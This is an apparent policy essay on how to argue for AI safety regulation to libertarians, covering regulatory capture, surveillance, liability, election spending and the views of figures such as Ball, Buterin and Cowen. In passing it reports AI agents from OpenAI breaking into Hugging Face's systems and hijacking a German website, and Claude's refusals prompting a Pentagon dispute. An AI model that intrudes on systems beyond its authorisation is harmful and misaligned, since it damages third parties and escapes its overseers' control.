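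Ball's strategy depends on the predictions that the agencies will intervene whether or not Congress acts and that a narrow law will restrain them. Suppose a libertarian scores the damage to freedom at 10 if the agencies take full control of AI and at 3 if a law gives them a limited role, and that a limited role has a one-in-five chance of growing into full control. The expected damage from passing the law is then 4.4 (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10). Without the law, the expected damage is 10 multiplied by the chance that the agencies take full control anyway, so the strategy is better only if that chance is above 44%.

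| Chance that a limited role grows into full control | Expected cost of passing the law | Ball is right if the chance of a takeover without the law is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7 | 37% |
| 20% | 4.4 | 44% |
| 50% | 6.5 | 65% |
| 80% | 8.6 | 86% |

The scores are invented, but they illustrate where Ball and a more suspicious libertarian disagree. Ball would favour the law in every row because he regards intervention as practically certain. Someone who thinks a takeover is avoidable and expects limited powers to grow most of the time would not favour it in every row.

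The events of 2026 support Ball's first prediction, since the administration used every power it could find. Support for his second is less clear, because a judge held Hegseth to the limits of the 2010 law, but a similar designation stood under the looser wording of the 2018 law. So a narrow law may well restrain officials, but only if legislators word it very carefully.

### Patel's objection

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued the opposite in April 2026, warning that vague safety powers would arm an authoritarian government. A legislator may write "catastrophic risk" or "threat to national security" with engineered pandemics in mind, but a later official can apply those words to a company he dislikes.

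If Congress had already let an agency suspend any model that posed an "unacceptable risk to national security", Hegseth could have argued in February that Claude's refusals met that test. The Pentagon made almost the same argument under laws about sabotage. A suspension would have cut off all of Anthropic's customers, including those with no connection to the military, and put Anthropic under far more pressure to give in. The government could then have used a power that safety advocates had created to force a company to remove its safety restrictions.

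Patel and Ball signed the same briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but they disagree about whether it is more dangerous to leave the state's role undefined or to give the state a role it can later abuse.

Precise definitions answer part of Patel's objection. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds for deaths and damage would make it hard for an official to act against a model that merely embarrassed the president. But a threshold of 50 deaths specifies only the size of the harm. Before suspending a model, the official still has to decide how likely the harm is and whether it is imminent, and a dishonest official can give whatever answer suits him. Officials can misuse even a simple reporting duty by fining an unpopular company for an omission they overlook in others. Still, the company could keep selling its model while it fought the fine in court.

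Patel's objection therefore counts most heavily against licences and emergency orders, and much less against published safety plans. But if no official may stop a model, preventing a disaster depends on lawsuits, insurance and the developer's own caution, which work badly when the possible damage is more than the developer could pay for. A person can reasonably accept that risk because they judge tyranny to be the greater danger, but the risk remains.

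### Whether enforcing AI rules needs surveillance

Libertarians can also object that the state has to watch people to enforce an AI rule. If enforcement requires a large new monitoring system, the rule creates some of the surveillance it was meant to prevent.

The amount of surveillance a rule requires depends mainly on how many people are able to break it. Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, so an agency can check whether each has published a safety plan by reading its website. A ban on training any model above a fixed level of ability would require more surveillance over time, because training gets cheaper. If the cost of building a given model falls by two-thirds each year, one that costs $1 billion today will cost about $1.4 million in six years. Thousands of businesses could then afford to build it, and the government would have to monitor how they all used their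 computers. Controls on chips would raise the same problem, since officials would need to know where the chips were and who was using them.

A rule that applies only to the largest developers at any given time avoids this, because the number of companies to watch stays small. But it doesn't control older abilities as they spread. An advocate who says a certain model is too dangerous for anyone to have can't also promise that enforcement will always involve just five companies.

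Rules against misuse also raise a worry about privacy, because somebody has to look at what customers ask AI models to catch one who is planning a cyberattack. Developers already do some of this voluntarily, and a customer who dislikes it can look for another provider. A legal duty to keep records and report suspicious users would remove that choice. American banks have worked under such a duty for decades, and they now send the Treasury millions of reports a year about their customers' transactions. In 1976, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect a customer's bank records, because the customer has shared the information with the bank. If courts treated conversations with AI models the same way, the government could collect people's medical questions, business plans and political opinions without a warrant.

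A safety law can avoid most of this by requiring companies to report on their own models, not their customers. OpenAI could have told officials about the break-in at Hugging Face without handing over any user's conversations, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out. When an investigator needs a customer's records, the law could require a warrant that names the customer. Requiring a warrant would make some criminals harder to catch, and an advocate who has warned a libertarian audience about AI surveillance should be willing to say so.

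## Regulatory capture: an argument used on both sides

Libertarians who fear government power over AI companies often also fear that the companies could use that power for their own benefit. Regulatory capture occurs when firms turn regulation meant to restrain them to their own advantage. Critics of AI safety rules say the largest developers want such rules in order to hold back competitors. Safety advocates reply that companies can also shape the law in their favor by keeping rules weak or preventing them.

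OpenAI revived the argument on 9 September 2026, when Lehane (2026), writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* calls this a reversal and notes that OpenAI had lobbied against some of the California bills it endorsed that day. Eighteen months earlier, Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) had described the top AI companies as shifting from "begging for regulation" to promoting growth and competition with China. In *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, Stanciuc (2026) comments that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

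### Stigler's theory and Yandle's coalition

In 1971, Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but most later discussion of capture starts from his paper.

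Stigler's reasoning begins with the state's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry can use that power to get a subsidy, keep out new competitors, hinder substitute products or fix prices. A subsidy is often the least attractive of these because newcomers will claim a share of it. American limits on oil imports cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The oil industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to share it with every new refiner. Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938.

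Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Nationally, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, which trucks did badly, and where the roads were better. Stigler included road quality because the public would worry about damage from heavy trucks, so his figures suggest that the public interest had some influence too.

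An essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming as the first weakness of Stigler's paper. Stigler accepted that governments sometimes impose rules an industry hates, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but he considered them exceptions. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the milder view of the economist Sam Peltzman, who thinks a rule can improve safety overall and still favour large firms. Established companies can bear the expense of proving a drug safe far more easily than small ones, and the banking rules of 2010 led many small banks to close. On Peltzman's view, a listener can grant that an AI rule would help the largest developers and still ask whether the added safety is worth the lost competition.

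Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* added an account of who supports such rules. As a government economist in the 1970s, Yandle was surprised that industry representatives feared he might succeed in abolishing costly regulations. He compared them to bootleggers who welcomed laws closing bars and liquor shops on Sundays because the laws brought them customers. Baptists campaigned for the same laws because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave politicians a respectable reason to act.

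In the AI version, the Baptists are people who fear a catastrophe and the bootleggers are large developers who want fewer rivals. But the bootleggers' profits have no bearing on whether the Baptists were right about drink.

A company's support for a rule does not prove capture either. Suppose a careful developer spends $1 billion a year on safety tests that a reckless competitor skips. A law requiring both to run the tests would remove the competitor's cost advantage, which would benefit the careful developer and also the people whom the reckless one endangers. The law would be capture if it protected the developer from competition without making anyone much safer. A company may also support a mild rule to avoid a harsh one, or because its managers are frightened of what they are building.

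### The case that safety rules protect large developers

Compliance has fixed costs. If a safety rule costs every developer $5 million a year, a start-up with $50 million in annual revenue loses a tenth of it. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) puts Anthropic on course for $65 billion a year in revenue, and the same rule would take less than a hundredth of one per cent of that. Nick Gillespie, in Reason in June 2026, recalls that when Mark Zuckerberg offered to help Congress regulate Facebook in 2018, he admitted that a larger company has the resources to follow additional rules and that a small one getting started might not.

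Licences can keep newcomers out completely. David Sacks called Amodei's ideas "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. The joke is about slow officials, but the economic danger is that officials will refuse a licence. Fortune answers that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but it doesn't answer the charge of capture, because we would expect an established industry to thrive if officials kept its competitors out.

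AI rules may do the most harm to open models, which anyone can download and run. Stigler wrote that butter producers wish to suppress margarine, and open models are a cheap substitute for the closed ones that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. A rule could harm open models without mentioning them. If a law required every developer to monitor its customers or withdraw a dangerous model, a company that had published its model could not comply, because it can't see who is using the copies or take them back. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* gives an example of what the public might lose. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, safeguards against hacking prevented it from using Anthropic's models, so it analysed the attack with GLM, an open Chinese model.

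Matthew Petti made a different argument in Reason in September. He doesn't think the leaders of AI companies are pretending to be afraid. He writes that the companies and their most alarmed critics share an almost religious belief in superintelligence, which leads them to support keeping AI in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly". In Yandle's terms, Petti is worried about the Baptists. Proving that executives are sincere doesn't answer his objection, which would stand even if nobody profited, because he thinks a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public understanding less about AI and less able to defend itself.

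### Whether "pacing" would create a cartel

The American Conservative does make the accusation about profit, against an essay Amodei published in September. Amodei wanted regulation of every American frontier developer, outside evaluators permanently based at the companies, and a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could discuss safety. The magazine calls this plan, which Amodei described as "pacing the frontier", a cartel. It points out that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose AI company was losing money, soon agreed with Amodei.

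The accusation makes some economic sense. Suppose two developers each spend $20 billion a year on training, mostly to keep up with the other. If both cut spending to $10 billion, neither loses customers and each saves $10 billion. Neither will cut alone, so they need an agreement and a way to enforce it, which a government could provide.

A sincere safety agreement works the same way, which makes Amodei's motives hard to judge. Two developers might each be willing to delay a release for three months of testing only if the other did too. People would have to look at the details of an agreement to tell which kind it was. Developers who only wanted time for tests could accept a limit that ends when a model passes them. They could also let officials record their conversations and bar any talk of prices or customers.

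The magazine compares Amodei's plan to the published freight rates that once helped railway cartels catch members offering secret discounts. This comparison is weaker, because safety reports don't reveal prices. But reports on how fast each company was training its models could help developers enforce an agreement to slow down, whatever their reason for making it.

The article also alleges that the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to him and his company. METR, which investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, has described some ties to the companies it studies. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes writes that METR had never accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations, but was then open to donations from some of their employees, excluding senior decision-makers. METR's donation page at Every.org now rules out gifts from anyone who works at a frontier AI company,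 or at their direction. But METR says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access to and free use of their models.

Even if no money changes hands, an evaluator that needs a company's permission to study its models has a reason not to offend it. Barnes adds that METR competes with AI companies for staff, so an evaluator's staff may be examining a future employer. METR's report on the break-in was unflattering to OpenAI, which suggests that these pressures didn't silence METR. A law that guaranteed evaluators access would make them less dependent on the companies' goodwill, but it would also give the state more power over the companies.

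### Companies that lobby against rules

Safety advocates can use Stigler's theory too, because companies also ask for immunity from lawsuits, standards they write themselves, and federal laws that override stricter state ones. If they succeed, the result may look like a free market even though the companies lobbied for it.

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules, while Public First wanted stricter regulation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes industry committees spending to block state AI laws and punish the politicians who promoted them. The figures below come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

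| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman | Dario Amodei |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the two networks spent $21.3 million on his race, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries. The figure for his race is slightly lower than the table's. The method came from the cryptocurrency industry, whose committee built up a huge fund in 2024 and used it to punish candidates who favoured regulation. This kind of spending can also influence politicians who aren't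 targeted, because they see what happened to Bores.

The side asking for regulation spent more and also relied on technology money, so the figures don't fit a simple story of industry against the public. A cynic could see two groups of investors paying for the rules that suit them. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of Anthropic's money went to elections. Leading the Future's money came from OpenAI's president and investors, not from OpenAI itself. After the Bores race, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million because so many OpenAI employees objected.

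The spending bought less than either side hoped. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate, lost despite more than $4.1 million in backing from Leading the Future. In Florida, the group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then came out for state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Stigler's theory helps explain this. He thought industries get their way because voters can't study every issue, and that informed voters would have rejected the oil quotas. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But voters are much less likely to notice how a bill defines an "incident", so lobbyists may still have considerable influence over the wording.

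Opponents of a bill also have an easier task than its supporters, because they need to block it only once, either in Congress or through a presidential veto. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman told supporters of regulation that nothing can pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

A libertarian can fairly reply that asking for no rules isn't asking for a favour, because a company that lobbies against a licence wants to be left alone and takes nothing from anyone else if it succeeds. That is true of licences, but immunity like Ball's safe harbour would take away an injured stranger's claim against a careless developer. A federal law that cancels state AI laws would also be a favour if it cancelled the ordinary state tort law under which a victim would sue. An advocate speaking to libertarians can therefore ask the industry's allies whether they would leave tort law alone, since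 anyone who wants no regulation and no lawsuits is asking the state for a privilege.

### Evidence that would reveal capture

A company's endorsement of a rule is, by itself, poor evidence of its motive. Suppose a listener thinks the company is equally likely to want to hurt its rivals or to be sincerely worried. If it would endorse a certain rule with 90% probability if it were selfish and 80% if it were worried, its endorsement raises the chance of the selfish motive only from 50% to 53%. Now suppose the rule exempts every small competitor and burdens the company itself. If the probabilities of endorsement were 10% for a selfish company and 40% for a worried one, an endorsement would lower the chance of the selfish motive from 50% to 20%. These percentages are invented, but they show why it is more useful to ask whom a rule burdens, whom it exempts, and whether its supporters accept rules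 that hurt them than to ask only whether a company endorsed it.

California's SB 53 places its strictest duties on OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies of their size, while its $500 million revenue threshold spares start-ups from them. That is close to the opposite of what Stigler's entry hypothesis predicts. It better fits his observation that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. He noted that the smallest oil refiners got import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest got 3.8%.

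The threshold doesn't remove the advantage of size among the companies it covers. A $5 million compliance bill would be 1% of revenue for a developer just above the line, 130 times the share Anthropic would pay. But that bill is unlikely to decide whether a company can compete with Anthropic, because training a frontier model costs so much more.

OpenAI's record on costly rules is mixed. It opposed SB 53 at first and later, according to Stanciuc, pushed to toughen it. Lehane says companies should have to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose security their models break during development, if the models reach its protected systems or confidential data. On the day of his statement, The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website that spring and that company officials had known for weeks without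 disclosing it. Victims who were notified would know whom to sue, so OpenAI is supporting a rule that could cost it money. But it endorsed four California bills only after the legislature had passed them, and Governor Newsom signed two of them the same day, so OpenAI risked little by supporting them.

SB 53 therefore doesn't look like a barrier against start-ups. It is harder to rule out that companies support it because it is weak. The maximum penalty of $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue for a company that earns $65 billion a year. However, OpenAI's Lehane also supports Illinois's SB 315, which requires yearly audits, and independent audits in a bill before the Massachusetts legislature. Opposing these measures would make more sense if OpenAI wanted a weak law to head off stronger ones. His support counts against that motive, though what OpenAI's lobbyists say about the final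 wording of a federal bill would be better evidence than a public statement.

### Thresholds, expiry dates and auditors

In 2023, *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, warned against "regulatory moats" around established companies. One of its suggestions was a duty that would apply only above a certain size or level of risk. OpenAI now says national rules should cover only the few laboratories building the most capable systems and shouldn't become a policy against open models.

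A revenue threshold is easy to check, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that raised billions from investors and trained a frontier model but sold nothing would be exempt. The threshold may also discourage growth, though probably not by much. A company with a 20% profit margin that had to pay $5 million on crossing the threshold would need another $25 million in sales to cover it.

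Lehane prefers a threshold based on what a model can do, which would measure danger better but would not protect small companies for long. He expects open models to approach today's frontier. If the law sets a fixed level of ability, start-ups and open models will reach it within a few years and have to comply. A law that covers only the most advanced models of the day will stop covering dangerous abilities once the leading companies move past them.

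Exempting small firms from AI safety rules, at any threshold, does not answer the accusation that the rules would create a cartel, because a cartel can exempt firms that are too weak to undercut it. The American Conservative mentions Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, who proposed government-backed trade associations during the Depression and exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees. An agreement among five frontier developers could restrict competition in the same way while exempting every start-up in the country.

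Expiry dates deal with a different problem. Yandle thought a rule was hard to abolish once its supporters had done the political work of getting it passed. Critics would normally need 60 senators to repeal a federal AI law, but if the law had an expiry date, its supporters would need 60 to keep it. Broughel's suggestion that licensing laws should lapse unless strong evidence supports them would also put the burden of proof on supporters. But an expiry date would let 41 senators end a law that was working, and an industry that had failed to stop the law would get another chance every few years. Congress can also renew a law out of habit. It passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits nuclear operators' liability, as a ten-year measure in 1957, and in 2024 it extended the act to 2065.

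If auditors competed, developers couldn't capture the whole system by winning over one agency, but they might choose the most lenient auditor, as with Ball's certifiers. Auditors could also become bootleggers, since every new audit requirement brings them customers. One remedy is to assign auditors by lottery and pay them from a common fund. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tried this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, along with random checks on the auditors' work. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. A lottery for AI auditors would still need somebody to decide who may enter it, and Stigler would expect the established auditors to lobby for a short list.

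## Libertarian and technology-industry figures who support AI rules

Listeners who distrust OpenAI's reasons for wanting regulation may be more likely to trust someone who usually opposes regulation but makes an exception for AI. Several well-known people in and around the technology industry seem to fit this description. But they fear different things and support different rules, and few have clearly called themselves libertarians.

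A libertarian can make this exception without giving up a principle. People who judge policies by their consequences dislike regulation largely because it slows technological progress, which usually makes everyone better off. Someone who expects one particular technology to kill everyone will want that delay, even if clumsy officials cause it.

Even a libertarian who is terrified of AI should oppose a rule that lowers the odds of a good outcome. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of turning out well if governments leave it alone. Intervention would double the chance that people keep control of AI to 20%, but in three out of four of those cases a dictatorship would control it. The chance of a good outcome would then fall to 5%.

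Mild worry about AI won't usually overcome a libertarian's dislike of regulation, so the libertarians who publicly support AI rules will tend to be unusually frightened of it. Their support is weak evidence of how worried other libertarians are.

### What each of them fears and wants

| Person | Main fear | What he has supported |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Extinction | A worldwide halt to training the most powerful systems |
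| Nate Soares | Extinction | The same halt, enforced by states |
| Jaan Tallinn | Extinction | A pause on training larger models |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Extinction | California's SB 1047 |
| Elon Musk | Extinction | A pause in 2023, SB 1047 in 2024 |
| Vitalik Buterin | Extinction, or permanent rule by AI or a central authority | Defensive technology, liability, an emergency cut in computing |
| Dean Ball | Catastrophic misuse | Disclosure and private certification |

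Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. In a 2023 article for Time, Yudkowsky said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. He and Soares argue that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI system much smarter than people would pursue the goals its builders intended, and that a system with other goals would probably wipe out humanity in pursuing them. Soares also proposed the idea of apocalypse insurance.

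Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute. In March 2023, the institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tallinn and Musk signed it.

Mowshowitz, a former trader, writes a long weekly newsletter on AI. He has some free-market credentials, having founded a small research group that campaigns against the Jones Act, which requires ships carrying goods between American ports to be American-built. In *AI #132 Part 2*, he dismisses an essay by the Cato Institute's chief executive as a cut-and-paste of standard arguments against regulation, though he is more receptive to those arguments in other contexts.

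Ball most clearly calls himself a libertarian. He writes in Hyperdimensional that he is also a conservative, and that "classical liberal" is mainly a term grown-up libertarians use to avoid being confused with adolescent ones. Musk called himself both "politically moderate" and a "utopian anarchist" in 2018. Buterin places his programme in the classical liberal tradition, which isn't quite the same as calling himself a libertarian. Other people sometimes count Yudkowsky as a libertarian, while Tallinn and Soares are known for their work on AI rather than their politics. An advocate who introduces anyone but Ball as a libertarian would need a quotation to support the description.

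### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, the second most valuable blockchain. According to Fortune (2023), he wrote a 10,000-word essay on technology in response to a manifesto by Marc Andreessen. The essay introduced "d/acc", which stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration (Buterin, *d/acc*, 2025).

"Acceleration" means he wants more technology. "Differential" and "defensive" mean people should speed up the technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as air filters, secure software and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make. "Decentralized" rules out safety schemes that depend on good people being in charge.

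Buterin thinks liberty depends on defence. Where attacking is easy, people live with a constant risk of disaster until somebody offers to protect them and then stays in power permanently. Libertarians who want a weak central authority therefore have a reason to want strong defences, and private companies and donors can build many of these without any new law.

The reply Buterin found most convincing came from people who work on AI safety, who said that defences might take decades to build, while superintelligent AI could arrive in a few years. His first answer is liability, which he likes because it doesn't depend on guessing what future models will look like. He would hold users liable before developers, because users decide what to do with a model. Developers would then have more reason to build tools that follow a person's instructions closely, and less reason to spy on customers or shut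 out whole countries.

Many users couldn't pay for the damage if they caused a catastrophe. Buterin replies that the average customer could, so developers would still want to sell products that keep their customers out of court. That incentive may work when the customers are banks and hospitals, but it does little about an anonymous criminal, and Buterin accepts that the law must also hold somebody with money liable. He would extend liability to developers and to deployers (the companies that offer a model as a service).

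He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system hijacks it to cause a catastrophe. Under that rule, Hugging Face could have owed damages if OpenAI's agents had used its servers to black out a city. An economist might approve, since a server's owner can often secure it more cheaply than anyone else. A follower of Rothbard would object that the law was punishing the victim of a break-in for having weak security.

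If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so officials couldn't favour one company by shutting down only its rivals' chips.

### How SB 1047 split them

California's SB 1047 forced people who worried about AI to take a position on a specific bill. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, wanted to prevent catastrophes such as the use of AI to develop biological weapons, according to BTW Media. The bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Quartz reported that developers would have had to test these models, build in safeguards and be able to shut them down at any time. The attorney general could have taken action against a developer whose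 model caused "severe harm". The bill didn't require any official to approve a model before its release.

Musk called the decision "a tough call" but said California should probably pass the bill because of the risk to the public. He compared AI to other potentially dangerous products that governments regulate. Fortune (2024) also listed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, among the bill's supporters, and Andreessen and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, among its opponents. Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section and supported it, and Anthropic gave it cautious support.

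Andreessen and OpenAI complained that the bill was vague and burdensome and could stifle open models. OpenAI also said that the federal government should set AI policy, according to a second report in Fortune (2024). Party was a poor guide to who supported the bill. The Democrats Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco, also opposed it, while Musk endorsed it six weeks after endorsing Trump.

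Ball opposed the bill, largely because it regulated models instead of what people do with them. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted something much stronger. A company could have complied and kept training larger models, so the bill was a poor test of their views.

Buterin disagreed with both camps. He didn't think the bill threatened open models, because Meta's Llama 3 was probably under the cost threshold. But he thought the threshold suited 2024 and would soon be out of date. By the end of that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million, a seventeenth of the bill's threshold. That sum covers only the final training run, not research or failed attempts, so the real gap was smaller. Buterin also pointed out that militaries are the most likely source of a disaster and that safety laws usually exempt them.

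Governor Newsom made a similar complaint about the threshold in his veto message, writing that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

### The same people after the veto

Musk agreed in September 2026 with Dario Amodei's call to slow frontier AI development, and xAI signed the White House accord. Musk supports regulation in general, but xAI had already sued to block a mild rule, California's requirement to disclose training data.

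In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute moved further from free-market views by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A month earlier, Yudkowsky and Soares had argued for a worldwide halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

When Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres in December 2025, Buterin rejected an immediate slowdown. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (2025) reports that he would rather build the "pause button" now and press it only if the danger grows. He thought limiting only very large data centres would be safer than limiting everyone, because it would leave small projects alone.

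Ball opposed SB 1047, then helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and later supported a narrow law on catastrophic risk. He opposes nearly all other AI regulation, which makes his support for this law more credible to sceptics.

### Similar politics, opposite conclusion

In his 2023 manifesto, Andreessen names Hayek as one of its patron saints and argues that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". In a separate essay that year, he called the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, because software is not alive and doesn't want anything. His argument about lost lives is serious and applies to any long pause. His argument that software doesn't want anything is weaker, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did a good deal of damage whether or not they wanted anything. It also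 doesn't address the risk of a criminal using a model to make a pathogen.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, wrote in a 2009 essay for Cato that he still called himself a libertarian. He was once among the largest donors to Yudkowsky's institute. By 2025, he was giving lectures on the Antichrist in which he named Yudkowsky as the kind of person who might fill the role. A libertarian can follow his political argument without the theology. A halt to AI works only if every country obeys, so somebody must be able to enforce it everywhere. People frightened of catastrophe might hand that power to a world government, which nobody could escape by moving abroad. This is a powerful objection to what Yudkowsky and Soares want, but it barely applies to SB 1047, which California could have enforced alone.

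Robin Hanson, who has said that he leans libertarian, has argued with Yudkowsky since 2008 about how suddenly AI will advance. Hanson expects many companies to improve AI gradually, as they have improved most technologies, so people would see problems while they were still small enough to fix. He also thinks much of the fear of AI is really a fear of descendants whose values differ from ours, which the future would bring even without AI. Still, he took the sudden scenario seriously enough to design a penalty for it, foom liability, though he thought it unlikely. Waiting to make rules would do little harm if Hanson is right about the speed, but the first clear warning may come too late if Yudkowsky is right.

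New evidence hasn't changed everyone's mind. James Pethokoukis, a free-market writer, conceded that Mythos, the Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, had changed the politics of AI, but he still rejected federal permission in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (2026). The title is compatible with testing a model without letting officials block it.

### Tyler Cowen's "perpetual interference"

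The economist Tyler Cowen falls somewhere between the two groups. In 2020 he coined the phrase "state capacity libertarianism" for a belief in both markets and a government that does its core jobs well. In *A simple model of AI governance* (2026), the short Marginal Revolution post that Ball borrowed the phrase from, Cowen trusts private companies with powerful AI more than he trusts the government, whoever is in power. But he expects a federal government that feels it has no control to "lunge and take over the whole thing", so he wants to let it interfere constantly but mildly.

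The post doesn't name a law, and a column Cowen published the same week suggests he was in no hurry for one. He describes an informal system in which AI companies keep the national security agencies informed about their new models. If the agencies saw something alarming, they would tell the president and Congress, who might then pass strict rules. Because the companies know this, they take care to show the agencies safe products.

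He believes this arrangement adapts faster than a statute. A law passed in 2024 would already have been badly out of date, because few outsiders then worried about AI agents. He admits the arrangement can't last forever, since somebody will eventually demand a formal answer about what companies may do.

Libertarians have reason to dislike the arrangement even while it lasts. A company can read a statute and challenge an official who misapplies it, but it has no way to appeal an official's informal hint. The June 2026 export order against Anthropic arose from much the same informal relationship. Federal officials issued it because they believed users had partly broken the safeguards on Fable 5, which Anthropic denied. Cowen objected strongly, saying such a move could cripple AI progress. He also disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board.

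Cowen might say that the order was the lunge he had predicted. But his model fits almost any event, because mild interference shows that it is working and a takeover shows that the government had too little control beforehand.

His other statements in 2026 leaned against new rules. The headline of *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026) gives a fair idea of his view of government efforts to slow AI development. The Cato Institute reported, with some unease, that he had signed an economists' statement calling for "guardrails and institutions", but the statement was mainly about jobs and the economy. In October, according to EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026), he favoured light regulation for now, arguing that overregulation will have decades to catch up. An advocate can fairly quote Cowen in support of some government involvement, but not in support of a particular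 safety law.

### Why the speaker might matter

A speaker who shares the audience's values doesn't have to prove that he understands why people fear regulators. A speaker who argues against his own side or interests also gives listeners a reason to believe him, because he has something to lose. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, for example, lost a primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change.

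The political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs tested this idea on climate change and described the results in The Monkey Cage (2018). They recruited 1,338 people online and showed them an article in which Republican senator James Inhofe denied the scientific consensus. One group read only the article. The others also read a correction from scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians. Each correction gave the same facts and closed with the same quotation. Everyone then answered, on a scale of 1 to 10, whether scientists agree that the climate is warming, whether people are causing it, and how serious it is.

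The Republican correction worked best on Republicans and independents. Its largest advantage was on seriousness, where it moved opinion up to 15% more than the scientists' correction. It also outperformed the Democratic correction in nearly every comparison. One of the Republicans it named was John Thune, who now leads Senate Republicans and said in 2026 that guardrails on AI made sense to him.

An earlier pilot with about 970 people shows the size of the effect more clearly. These are the average ratings from its Republican participants.

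| Who corrected the senator | The climate is changing | People are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Democrats | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Scientists | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Republicans | 7.6 | 6.2 |

The 1.2-point gap between a Republican correction and no correction is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 0.4-point gap between Republicans and scientists easily could be, because each of those groups had only about 50 or 60 people. The pilot also used different quotations for different speakers, so the wording may explain some of the difference. The main experiment fixed that, but only a fifth of its participants were Republicans.

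The bigger limitation for AI rules is that Benegal and Scruggs measured beliefs about a problem, not support for regulation. A libertarian can accept that a danger is serious and still oppose regulating it. Benegal and Scruggs also studied party loyalty, which many libertarians don't feel.

*The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) later tested corrections about COVID-19, climate change and vaccines. According to a summary by PoliSciData, however, consensus messages worked no better when they came from the participant's own side, although opposition from the other party made them less credible. Avoiding a speaker the audience dislikes may therefore matter more than finding one it admires.

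### How credible each messenger is

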